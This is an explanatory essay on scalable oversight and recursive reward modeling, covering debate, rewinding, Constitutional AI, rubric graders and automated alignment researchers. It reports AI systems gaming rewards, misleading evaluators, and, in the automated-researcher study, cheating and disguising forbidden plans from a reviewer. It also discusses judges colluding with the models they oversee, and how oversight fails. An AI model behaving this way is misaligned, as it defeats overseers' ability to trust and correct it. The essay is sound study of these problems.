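Debate helped in three pairings and made no measurable difference in two. In the three where it helped, the critic was clearly better than the unassisted judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion without testing it. The strong model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, so that advantage alone did not predict whether debate would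 help. This qualifies the assumption behind recursive reward modeling, because an assistant may find evaluation easier than production and still add nothing to the judge's own evaluation.

Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions they accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they did not reject many more correct ones. Elasky and colleagues consider accepting wrong solutions the more important error for training. Rewarding a wrong solution teaches the policy to repeat it, while failing to reward a correct one only misses a chance to reinforce it.

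A single critique accounted for nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no difference to the verdicts. The method therefore takes much less work than a full debate and is quite close to what Saunders and colleagues tried in 2022. Giving the judge a second independent advocate instead of a critic did not produce the same improvement on code.

Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The size of the effect also depended on the wording of the judge's prompt, and a simpler prompt cut the gain in the first pairing from 14.0 to 7.3 points. No people served as judges. The researchers did not train a policy on the labels, and they warned that better labels would not guarantee a better or more robust policy.

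### Mistakes that nobody can locate

A critique helps only if the critic can find the mistake. In Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, the honest side often could not find it. Alignment researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed an answer in 2025, called prover-estimator debate. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, estimates how probable each smaller claim is, so it does not have to identify the false one. To apply this to Barnes and Christiano's example, suppose the prover's argument needs two claims about the factors of a large number, and at least one of them must be false. An estimator that cannot tell which one is false can give each a probability of 50 percent. The argument then has at most a 50 percent chance of being right, so the judge has reason to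 doubt it without knowing where it fails.

Elasky and colleagues describe prover-estimator debate as theoretical work meant to reduce the risk of arguments that persuade but are hard to evaluate. Their experiment does not test it. The problems had answers a program could check, and in the successful pairings the critic could usually give useful feedback on errors.

Debate also assumes that one debater is telling the truth. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid this assumption for some tasks. It considers an AI system that reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company has broken. An expert could check the report by reading all the records, but that would be far too expensive for a single training label.

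Suppose a report depends on thousands of small judgments and can be wrong only if more than 5 percent of them are wrong. If the report is wrong, an overseer who checks 60 judgments at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error ($1 - 0.95^{60}$). A dishonest system might try to avoid detection by adjusting each answer to fit the questions it has already been asked. The overseer can prevent this by saving the system's state before the first question and restoring it before each later one. The system then has no record of earlier questions, so its answers can't depend on them.

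Guan and colleagues prove that a more elaborate version of this works, and they test it with a small image classifier in place of a human judge. Even when the full computation used as many as 67 million of the classifier's judgments, far too many for a person to make, a typical check needed about 76, which a person could make in an afternoon.

The savings from sampling depend on the conclusion still holding when a small fraction of the steps are wrong. Many important tasks can fail because of a single mistake, such as a bad line that makes a program unsafe or a false step that invalidates a proof. Sampling is therefore most likely to miss the error in arguments with a single hidden flaw, like those in the physics debates. The guarantee also fails if the system can store notes somewhere that rewinding does not reset.

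### Training on weak judgments

Critiques, debate and rewinding are all meant to improve the overseer's judgments. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI explored a different possibility, which they called weak-to-strong generalization. They trained a strong model on a weaker model's labels to see whether the strong model would learn the task and outperform the weaker one. Elasky and colleagues cite this work as evidence that weak supervision can bring out a strong model's abilities.

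The idea is plausible because a strong model may already have most of the skill it needs. The labels then only have to show which task the developers want done, and they can do that even if some are wrong. Suppose a novice marks chess moves as good or bad and occasionally makes random mistakes. A strong model trained on these marks may still learn to play good moves, because the mistakes follow no pattern that it could learn instead. But if the novice always overvalues the queen, the mistakes do follow a pattern, and the model can learn it.

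Wen and colleagues' programming experiment shows the risk of mistakes of the second kind. Their reward ignored every difficult test, and the model learned to pass easy tests without becoming noticeably better at the task. They used reinforcement learning, which actively searches for whatever earns a reward, so their result does not contradict what Burns and colleagues found by training on labels. But the 2017 and 2018 plans also relied on reinforcement learning.

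Developers who depend on generalization also need a way to check whether it has worked. In an experiment, researchers can compare the strong model's answers with correct ones. On a task that people can judge only weakly, a model that has surpassed its teacher may receive similar ratings to one that has learned to give answers the teacher mistakenly approves. Better judgments would still help developers tell the two models apart.

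### From better judgments to better systems

Few researchers have trained a system on assisted judgments. OpenAI did so in 2021 with its book summarizer, but evaluators compared the higher-level summaries with the model's own earlier summaries, not with the book. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues trained models to write solutions that a smaller model could check. Elasky and colleagues point out that this method aims to make solutions easy to follow, which is not the same as making their conclusions true.

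Saunders and colleagues listed training on assisted evaluations as a possible next step, which would show whether the gains from assistance persist under optimization. Suppose critiques help people catch 45 percent of planted flaws instead of 27 percent. Training might then reduce flaws of every kind, or it might mostly reduce those that the critic describes well. The second outcome is a serious possibility because Wen and colleagues' models learned to avoid the errors that evaluators usually looked for.

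The control condition gives some reason for optimism, because the same training with a perfectly accurate reward made the models more accurate and less misleading. Human judgments made with AI help would be less accurate than that reward but more accurate than unaided judgments, and no experiment has yet shown how accurate they must be to produce most of the benefit.

### When the overseer falls further behind

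The plan also requires assistance to keep working as the systems under supervision improve. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with four games in which one model oversees another of different ability. They measured ability with Elo ratings. At a gap of 400 points, the weaker of two chess players can expect to score about 1 point for every 10 the stronger one scores:

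$$P(\text{weaker wins}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{400/400}} = \frac{1}{11} \approx 9\%.$$

However, general ability and skill at a particular kind of oversight do not rise at the same rate. Engels and colleagues therefore fitted a curve for each game, relating a model's general rating to its performance as the overseer or as the system being overseen. Each curve is flat at both ends, where a model is too weak to play at all and where more ability no longer helps.

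They then used these curves to calculate how often nested oversight would succeed. In nested oversight, a trusted model supervises a stronger one, which becomes the trusted supervisor of a still stronger one, as in Christiano's original loop. For a general gap of 400 points, the success rates were:

| Game | Nested oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
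| Backdoor code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fell further when the systems to be overseen were stronger. They come from a theoretical model fitted to games between AI systems, so they are not forecasts for a real training program with people in it, but the differences between the games are still informative. In debate, where an honest participant can answer the dishonest one, oversight succeeded several times more often than in the other three games, but it still failed almost half the time.

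A failure rate like that would be unacceptable in the chain of systems hoped for in 2018, which were supposed to remain trustworthy as they passed far beyond human ability. Leike's 2022 goal is less demanding, because the chain would only have to reach a system good enough to do alignment research. How much less demanding it is depends on the gap in ability between that system and the people and assistants checking its work.

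## Do the AI graders used in training today amount to recursive reward modeling?

The AI graders used in training today only partly amount to recursive reward modeling. Developers now have AI models grade the work of other models, and those grades shape what the next model learns, much as Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018. But in recursive reward modeling the AI system helps a person judge, whereas in the best-documented methods in use today it makes most of the judgments itself, and people contribute a list of principles, a rubric or a small set of examples. For much of mathematics and code, developers need no human or AI grader, because a program can check the answer.

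### Judging by written principles

Training on a model's judgments instead of a person's is called AI feedback. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic made it well known with *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted an assistant that would turn down harmful requests and explain why. Their earlier assistant often refused to discuss anything controversial because it had learned from human raters who rewarded evasive replies. They trained the new one without human labels of harm.

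They began with an assistant that ordinary reward learning had trained to be helpful, and then proceeded as follows:

1. They collected 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. People had written 42,496 of them, and a language model wrote the rest. One prompt asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the helpful assistant recommended an app.
2. They told the assistant to criticize its reply according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and then to rewrite it. The critique called the hacking an invasion of privacy, and the new reply advised against it. They did this four times for each prompt.
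3. A fresh language model learned to imitate the rewritten replies, along with helpful answers to ordinary requests.
4. That model wrote two replies to each harmful prompt. Another model, the feedback model, read both replies and a principle and chose between them. One principle asked which reply a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.
5. A reward model learned from these 182,831 AI choices and from 135,296 human comparisons of how helpful replies were.
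6. Reinforcement learning trained the model from step 3 on the reward model's scores.

The last two steps are ordinary reward learning, except that a model supplied 57 percent of the comparisons.

When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing between two replies, it gave its choice a probability close to 100 percent, and policies trained on those labels wrote more extreme replies. Bai and colleagues therefore kept every probability between 40 and 60 percent. If the reward model follows the formula from the 2017 experiments, a label of 99 percent pushes the scores of two replies 4.6 points apart, while a label of 60 percent pushes them only 0.4 points apart. With the limit in place, the reward model still learns which reply is better, but it learns a smaller difference between them.

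Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels of harm, at the same level of helpfulness. The comparison was somewhat biased toward AI feedback, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer replies that were not evasive, while the older human labels came from raters who had no such instruction and probably rewarded evasion. Too much training also led to a familiar kind of reward hacking, in which the assistant became harsh or added "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

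Nobody had trained the feedback model on human judgments of its grading. It was usually a language model with no further training. In the version that reasoned first, it was the helpful assistant, which had learned from human feedback to answer requests, not to grade replies. CriticGPT, by contrast, learned from contractors' ratings of its critiques. Bai and colleagues did test whether models could grade before relying on them. On 438 comparisons that people had prepared, large models that reasoned first were nearly as accurate as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

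Crowdworkers could also judge the replies without help. Bai and colleagues called their approach "scaling supervision" and described Constitutional AI as an extreme form of it. But they thought it might also provide oversight for systems beyond human level, if the supervisor stayed aligned and its abilities kept pace. Their long-term aim was to make human supervision as effective as possible, not to remove it.

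Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, applied AI feedback to subtler behavior, such as a model expressing a desire for power or self-preservation. They argued that human feedback might not reduce such behavior automatically, and found that feedback based on written principles prevented models from expressing it. The principles directed the grader to statements that human raters might not have been looking for, but a person with the same instructions could recognize most of them too.

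### Grading with a rubric

A principle such as "choose the less harmful reply" applies to every conversation. A rubric is a list of criteria for one kind of task, or even for a single question. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes how to turn a rubric into a reward for a research assistant that searches for sources and writes long answers with citations. Let $x$ be the question, $y$ the answer, $r_k$ the $k$th criterion and $w_k$ its weight. A language model acting as judge scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and the reward is

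$$S(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{Judge}(r_k,y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}.$$

Suppose the question is whether bus lanes shorten journeys. The rubric gives a weight of 3 to citing measured travel times, 2 to covering the effect on other traffic, 1 to admitting what the evidence leaves open, and −3 to inventing a figure. An answer that fully meets the first criterion, half meets the second and ignores the third gets a reward of $(3+1+0)/6$, or 0.67. If it also contains an invented figure, the reward falls to 0.17.

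According to *DR Tulu*, concrete criteria leave less room for a judge's biases and make scores more consistent. In recursive reward modeling, Leike and colleagues wanted a person to divide an evaluation into parts that together cover everything important, and a rubric does part of this work. Like the person's division, a rubric can miss something important. If no criterion covers the quality of sources, for example, the assistant can earn full marks with bad ones.

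Much therefore depends on who writes the rubric. *IterSynth* (2026) trains an AI system for searching and summarizing, and has a version of Anthropic's Claude write the rubric. Claude compares a successful and an unsuccessful attempt at a task and lists what distinguishes them. It does this for 20 pairs, then merges the lists into at most five criteria for each of the system's two roles. The criteria stay the same throughout reinforcement learning. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) automates more of the work. One model proposes criteria, writes and edits sample answers, and compares them, for up to ten rounds. During training, a different model scores each answer against the finished rubric.

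*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses human preferences and reinforcement learning to train a model that writes rubrics. On a benchmark of research reports, agents trained with its rubrics did better than agents trained with general rubrics written by people or rubrics written by GPT-5. This method is closer to the 2018 proposal, because human preferences train a system that then helps evaluate another system's work. However, people have no further role once the rubric writer is trained, whereas in recursive reward modeling a person would use the rubric to judge the reports.

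A fixed rubric is less fragile than the frozen reward models in the Atari experiments, because the judge still reads every new answer. But if the policy learns to write bad answers that satisfy all five criteria, the judge will keep rewarding them until someone adds a criterion that those answers fail.

Developers of large models also use these methods. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds criteria of this kind in the training or data preparation of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, all from Chinese developers. For chat and role-playing, GLM-5's developers used criteria such as creativity, coherence and consistency over long conversations. The survey adds that developers often document these practices only partially, which makes it hard to tell how much human judgment went into them.

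### Reward models that reason before scoring

The reward model of 2017 produced only a number, whereas a generative reward model is a language model that can write out its reasoning before it gives a score. DeepSeek used a generative reward model, along with rubric-guided training data, for tasks that are hard to check automatically.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training the same model to produce answers and to judge them. The paper claims that this makes the scoring highly robust and that the model needed only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations" because it could apply its own reasoning to new tasks.

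Of the current methods, this one comes closest to training an assistant to evaluate, but it also makes the judge and the author more alike. If the model has wrongly learned that two medicines are safe to take together, it may recommend them in an answer and then approve the answer for the same reason. In the 2018 proposal, a person stood between the two systems. Someone who knew about medicine might notice the mistake and could correct both the answer and the grader, but someone who didn't would probably miss it.

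DeepSeek's training also includes distillation. DeepSeek first trains more than ten specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and programming, then trains a single model to match what they would write. In iterated amplification, the model instead learns from a person assisted by AI.

### What verifiable rewards changed

For some tasks developers have returned to rewards that no one needs to learn. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing an answer with a known one or running a program's unit tests. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) writes it as

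$$r(x,\hat y) = \mathrm{match}(y,\hat y) \in \{0,1\},$$

where $\hat y$ is the model's answer and $y$ the correct one. The paper treats this as a rubric with a single criterion, correctness, which a program can score.

In Christiano and colleagues' 2018 classification, an automatic check is an algorithmic signal, like the score in a board game. Reward learning was meant for tasks without such a signal. Language models made automatic checks usable on many more tasks, because they can attempt any mathematics problem with a known answer and any programming task with tests. The argument that reward learning saves human evaluation time doesn't apply to these tasks, since a computer can check a million numerical answers quickly.

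A simple check can also be safer than an elaborate score. *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid* (Sahoo, 2025) compared several rewards for training a small model on school mathematics. One reward mainly checked whether the final answer was right. Another gave partial credit for close answers, fluent text and signs of careful reasoning. The model trained with the first reward got 40 percent of the test problems right, and the model trained with the second got 28 percent. The second model quickly improved on the parts of its reward that were easy to satisfy, such as fluency, but made little progress on correctness. The experiment used one run per reward and 100 test problems, so it illustrates the danger of proxy rewards but is too small to show how large that danger is.

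Automatic checks can grade work that few people could judge. In one of DeepSeek's evaluations, the model writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step. A proof counts only if a strict verifier accepts it, so nobody has to follow the argument. A person still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, but that is usually much easier than checking a long proof.

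Most valuable work has no such check. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) observes that verifiable rewards are useful only where a correct answer exists and can be verified, which is not the case for a city's transit plan, for example. Unit tests can also be incomplete, as they were in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment.

Even a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound work. Suppose a student reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. The result matches the answer key, but the method fails for almost any other fraction. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), another survey, describes rubrics that penalize false steps in mathematical reasoning that a reward based only on the final answer would miss. It also reports one study in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than using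 either alone.

Researchers often call a task "non-verifiable" if it has no automatic check, even when people can judge the result. For example, no program can verify that a story is moving, but most readers can tell. The 2018 proposal was aimed at work that people could not judge either. A rubric grader that scores stories solves the problem of the missing automatic check, but its success is little evidence that graders would work on tasks people can't judge.

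### How the methods compare with the 2018 proposal

The table applies the five tests for recursive reward modeling to each method.

| Test | Constitutional AI | Rubric graders | DeepSeek's generative reward model | Verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A learned reward model supplies the reward | Yes | Partly: a general-purpose model often scores the criteria | Yes | No |
| Reward modeling trained the assistant | Sometimes, but for helpfulness, not grading | In one case, human preferences trained the rubric writer | Partly: training covered judging, with few human annotations | There is no assistant |
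| The assistant's work shapes the next system's reward | Yes, without a person in between | Yes, usually without a person in between | Yes, without a person in between | No |
| The task is beyond unaided human judgment | No | Sometimes; long research reports are at least costly to check | Not necessarily; the tasks are hard to check automatically | Sometimes, as with long formal proofs |
| People judged the first assistant and keep judging with its help | No for harm; people judge helpfulness unaided | Rarely | People supply a few annotations | No; people supply answers or tests |

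All three methods that use AI graders pass the third test in one sense, because one model's evaluations affect what another learns. They do worst on the last test, because people may write the rules, provide examples or inspect the results, but they don't routinely use the grader's findings to reach their own judgments. The 2021 book summarizer did better on this test, since evaluators relied on the model's earlier summaries when they made their choices.

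### What Google DeepMind says about oversight

Google DeepMind still plans to help people judge AI systems' outputs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls this amplified oversight. Shane Legg co-wrote both this paper and the 2017 paper on human comparisons. The aim is for a person's feedback to be as good as it would be if they understood all of the AI system's reasons for an output and had unlimited time to reflect.

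Their example is a legal contract several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that it does what the client wants. A second AI system, trained to find flaws in contracts, could point to a few lines, and a person could quickly decide whether those lines are a problem. Leike and colleagues described this division of labor in 2018.

Shah and colleagues list iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling among the possible methods for amplified oversight. They think the difficulty with recursive reward modeling is choosing the simpler tasks on which to train the assistants. They plan to focus on debate, partly because they can study its theoretical properties before superhuman systems exist. They write that amplified oversight generally keeps people involved in training, evaluation and monitoring, but that people can delegate some judgments as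 they come to trust the AI system more. The form this involvement should take is an open question.

Shah and colleagues add a cheaper grader for much the same reason Christiano gave in 2016, that careful judgments cost too much to collect for everything. They note that developers typically trained a reward model to approximate these judgments, but can now simply instruct a language model to grade, as in Constitutional AI. OpenAI uses written rules in a related way in deliberative alignment, which Shah and colleagues describe as having a model use extra computation to reason about safety rules and check them against its task.

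For graders that are inexpensive to run, Shah and colleagues suggest "bootstrapping", in which the previous generation of AI, already aligned, judges the new one. That resembles the 2018 chain of agents and raises the problem Hubinger identified, that a judge with aims of its own might deliberately overlook bad behavior. They think such collusion would be hard to sustain, because a judge that let a harmful action pass half the time would still report it often enough for training to discourage it or for developers to notice. Developers could also plant failures in real outputs and see whether the judge reports them, though this works only if the judge can't tell planted failures from real ones.

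Under this plan, judges should detect when they are uncertain and request better guidance, so the inexpensive grader handles routine cases and refers difficult ones for review. If a person with AI assistance decides those cases and developers train the grader on the decisions, the process has much of the structure proposed in 2018. Shah and colleagues describe their approach as exploratory, and it is a research plan rather than an account of how Google trains its current models.

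They also explain why the plan is hard to test today. If an experiment uses an easy task, ordinary human feedback works well enough, so assistance makes little difference. If the task is too hard, current AI systems can't provide useful assistance, so training can't start.

### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has been testing a different use of AI in alignment, similar to the automated researcher that OpenAI made its goal in 2022. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports on agents built from Claude Opus 4.8.

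The agents worked on ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs), with five agents working on each failure in parallel. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a way to train a small model, and wrote a short paper about the method before seeing any results. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate evaluator. It then looked at all the agents' scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

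The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed:

$$\mathrm{closed} = \frac{\mathrm{score}-\mathrm{baseline}}{1-\mathrm{baseline}}.$$

Raising a benchmark result from 40 to 70 percent closes half the gap to 100 percent. The evaluator combined the results from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which is zero if even one of them shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't score well by solving one benchmark and ignoring the others.

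For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. It still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best ideas from 28 human safety researchers, and did so on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas. But the researchers had up to eight hours to write a proposal and could not test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

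The researchers also tried using a weaker model to improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus 4.8. Its best data set had only about 2,400 examples. Anthropic presented the test as a step toward having future versions of Claude align their more capable successors.

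The result is encouraging but limited. The supervisor was only slightly weaker than the model it supervised, scoring 156 against 158 on the index that Chen and colleagues used to compare general ability. Sonnet 5 had also searched for data that would improve results on the same kind of audit that produced the final score.

The agents design training methods and don't help a person judge another system's work, so this is not recursive reward modeling. A method succeeds or fails on benchmarks and automated audits, though some of these use AI judges. Chen and colleagues chose these failures because they were measurable, and distinguished them from harder problems such as scalable oversight. They cite Aleksandr Bowkis, Geoffrey Irving and others, who argued in a 2026 paper that automated research can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, where flawed human judgment lets mistakes through.

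Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes an earlier experiment on a problem closer to oversight, in which agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Better such methods could make a weak overseer more useful, but people would still need to know whether the strong model had learned what they wanted on tasks they couldn't check.

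Chen and colleagues also found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, which gave their developers a reason to keep checking. In most of these attempts, the agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a lucky score, but some agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. The agents often revealed their intentions in their written reasoning, but Anthropic warns that future models may not.

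Harder failures may bring back the cost problem in a new form. Some may appear only after an AI system has worked for days, so testing each proposed fix could take many long runs. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

### The same idea, or a different one?

One can read today's graders as a form of the recursive reward modeling proposed in 2018. Leike and colleagues expected people to delegate more as they added levels, and even in the 2017 experiments people saw only a little of the agent's behavior. Bai and colleagues similarly describe ordinary reward learning as already a step toward scaled supervision, since the reward comes from a model and not directly from a person. On this view, Constitutional AI further reduces the human share of supervision but keeps the basic method, in which developers use one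 model to supervise the next and people decide what counts as good.

The other reading is that the method has lost its human anchor. Let $H$ be the person, $A_k$ the system in training and $P$ a set of written principles or criteria. The two designs are

$$\text{2018:}\quad A_k = \mathrm{Train}(H \text{ with help from } A_{k-1}),$$

$$\text{AI feedback:}\quad A_k = \mathrm{Train}(A_{k-1} \text{ applying } P).$$

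In recursive reward modeling, a person weighs the assistant's findings at every level. With today's AI graders, the person contributes mostly through $P$, and the grader decides what the words in it mean in each case. Leike and colleagues hoped that each aligned agent would help produce an aligned successor, and that hope relied on people judging the assistants' work as well as the final result.

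For the methods that developers have documented, the second reading is more accurate. People still correct the system, but they do so by changing the principles that the grader applies. When Anthropic's assistant began to lecture users and reassure them that they were valued, researchers read the replies, saw what was wrong and rewrote the principles. They could do this because the replies were easy to judge. If a grader approved a subtly flawed economic policy, people reading the policy might see nothing wrong and have no reason to change the principles. They would need help to find the flaw, which the assistants in the 2018 proposal were meant to provide.

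## Was it right to start with reward learning?

Starting with reward learning was a sound choice, but the rest of the plan was not ready to use it. Every later stage needed a way to train AI systems on scarce human judgments, and the 2017 experiments showed that this was possible. But the next stages needed much larger language models than Christiano had expected. In the meantime, companies used reward learning to build popular chatbots, and critics argue that this brought dangerous AI closer.

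### What could the first step show?

Starting with reward learning could rule out one way for the plan to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that the plan works only if four conditions hold: AI systems can learn from a modest number of human judgments, people can divide up the evaluation of hard tasks, AI assistants help honestly, and errors stay small from one round to the next. In 2016 a skeptic might have given the first condition a 30 percent chance and each of the others 50 percent. If the four are independent, the plan has about a 4 percent chance of working. Confirming the first condition raises this to 12.5 percent, while a clear failure there would have lowered it to nearly zero.

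An experiment like that is worth running even if the plan would still probably fail after the experiment succeeded. It was also cheap, since the human feedback for one Atari game cost about $36. If agents had needed millions of comparisons to learn Pong, researchers would have known early that this problem affected amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling.

The 2017 experiments could not raise the other three probabilities. The people who compared clips had no assistants, so the experiments did not test whether assistants would help honestly. Each comparison took seconds, so nobody had to divide it into parts. No trained agent helped judge a later one, so errors could not pass from one round to the next. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike still described the proposals for scalable oversight as ideas and admitted "we don't really know how well they work".

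Researchers could have studied some of this without reward learning. Ought used only human participants to test whether people can divide up an evaluation, and that work could have started before anyone had trained an agent on comparisons. More early work like this might have shown sooner how hard the division is, although Ought's own results were too weak to settle the matter. Researchers do need reward learning to find out whether an assisted judge stays reliable while a policy is training to win that judge's approval.

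The early work also gave researchers a baseline for judging other methods. In a 2022 online discussion, one participant listed this among the reasons safety researchers had worked on human feedback. Anyone who claims that debate produces better-behaved systems has to show that it beats plain human feedback, so they need a working version of human feedback to compare it with. The same participant thought that by then safety researchers should no longer spend much time refining human feedback, and pointed to OpenAI's work on critiques as a better use of their time.

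### Did it speed up AI?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, replied to Christiano's 2023 defense of the research. ChatGPT had been released about two months earlier, and Habryka argued that reward learning was almost the only difference between it and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He attributed at least half of that effect to reward learning.

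Christiano thought reward learning had contributed much less. OpenAI had already released one model tuned on example answers and a similar one trained with reward learning, and the comparisons he had seen showed a real but modest improvement. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded because it was built for conversation, was easy to try, and let the public discover how far language models had come since GPT-3. He thought that a model trained to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that even without ChatGPT, people would have noticed the progress by the time GPT-4 came out.

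Some of his own team's results count against the claim that imitation works nearly as well. In the Reddit experiments, evaluators much preferred summaries from a small model trained on human feedback to those from a far larger model trained only by imitation. The advantage was more than modest, although part of it came from summary length, and choosing between summaries is not the same as choosing a chatbot.

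Average quality may also be the wrong measure. Another commenter suggested that reward learning does more to prevent bad answers than to improve good ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely by how badly it can behave. Habryka thought Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, was an example when it became aggressive toward users in February 2023. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without reward learning. Habryka argued that, if the guess was right, reward learning determined whether a company could sell such a product.

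Sydney is weaker evidence than it looks. It often repeated itself, which another commenter had not seen in earlier models trained without reward learning, so Microsoft may simply have trained it poorly. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained it. Sydney could also search the web, and users planted pages for it to find.

### From billions of dollars to weeks

Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreeing once Habryka explained what he was counting. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including internal spending by companies like Google. Ten billion dollars is 2 to 5 percent of that, and Christiano said he could probably accept an increase of this size.

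They then discussed how much sooner artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work, would arrive because OpenAI released ChatGPT. Christiano guessed one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed 8 to 16. Habryka expected the new money to go more directly toward AGI than most AI spending does, and he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made competition between companies much worse. He was most worried about the number of companies joining the race, partly because he thought it would make regulation harder.

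Those figures describe the release of ChatGPT, which involved many decisions besides the use of reward learning. If reward learning accounts for half of the effect, Habryka's range becomes four to eight weeks. Christiano separately guessed that his own work on reward learning and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress over that period by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. These two estimates are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is about four days.

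Christiano called these wild guesses, and Habryka's guesses rest on equally uncertain assumptions. Both men also had a position to defend. Christiano had helped invent the method, and Habryka had been warning for two years that it would help companies sell AI.

Even if the work did speed up AI development, Christiano doubted that slowing it by keeping AI less useful would have made AI safer. He thought people would have underestimated AI for longer, then increased investment more abruptly once they realized what it could do. He also expected most effective safety work to happen once researchers had systems close to being dangerous, so time gained before then would help less. He compared keeping AI less useful to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones. But his argument does not address Habryka's concern about the number of competitors, because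 companies that join a race early may still be in it when dangerous systems are built.

### Would others have done it anyway?

Christiano's main defense was that someone else would soon have developed reward learning for language models. He said that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, already specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have stayed away from the work if colleagues had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. He wanted to see companies with no connection to Christiano's circle adopt the method, and said that Anthropic, the only other company he knew of with such a system, had many of the same people.

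He overlooked DeepMind's Sparrow, but Irving worked on it after leaving OpenAI, so it is poor evidence of independent invention.

Defenders who discount the harm of this work because others would have done it anyway must also discount its benefits. Habryka noticed this tension, recalling that people had told him both that their work on reward learning made a difference and that it would not speed up AI much.

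Christiano argued that doing the work early let researchers start on the next problem sooner, before the method had much commercial value. He also argued that it encouraged developers to adopt a clean, flexible method whose reward they can change, rather than cruder fixes that don't give them that control. If he is right, much of the benefit of starting in 2017 depends on what researchers did with the extra time.

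### The models were too small

Christiano said the objection he found most compelling was that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop reward learning and worked in the meantime on methods suited to smaller models. Most of the research meant to follow reward learning did not work well even with GPT-3, and seemed to start working only with later models.

He had expected debate and the division of tasks to start giving interesting results with models the size of Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and said he was off by about two orders of magnitude. Outsiders generally estimate that Curie has around 7 billion parameters. If he meant parameters, his corrected figure would be about 700 billion, four times the size of the largest GPT-3.

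Later experiments mostly support him. The 175-billion-parameter book summarizer gained little from training on the upper levels of the task, and the critic that found more bugs than paid reviewers came from the GPT-4 family. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter assistant had already improved people's answers to exam questions in 2022, but the participants were only asking a chatbot for help, which is much easier than running a debate or a tree of subtasks.

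Larger models also reduced the problem that reward learning was meant to solve. Christiano recalled discussing with colleagues whether later models might predict human judgments so well that developers would hardly need to collect new ones. Constitutional AI and today's rubric graders come close to this. The work on learning from a few thousand comparisons therefore mattered most for the models of its time, though developers still need some human judgments to check a grader's predictions.

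The case for waiting for larger models assumes that they would have arrived just as soon without work on reward learning. Amodei has suggested that reward learning was one of the reasons OpenAI built them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*, he said in an interview released on July 30, 2025 (The Singju Post, 2025) that the method did not work on models the size of GPT-1, so his team needed GPT-2 and GPT-3 to test and refine it.

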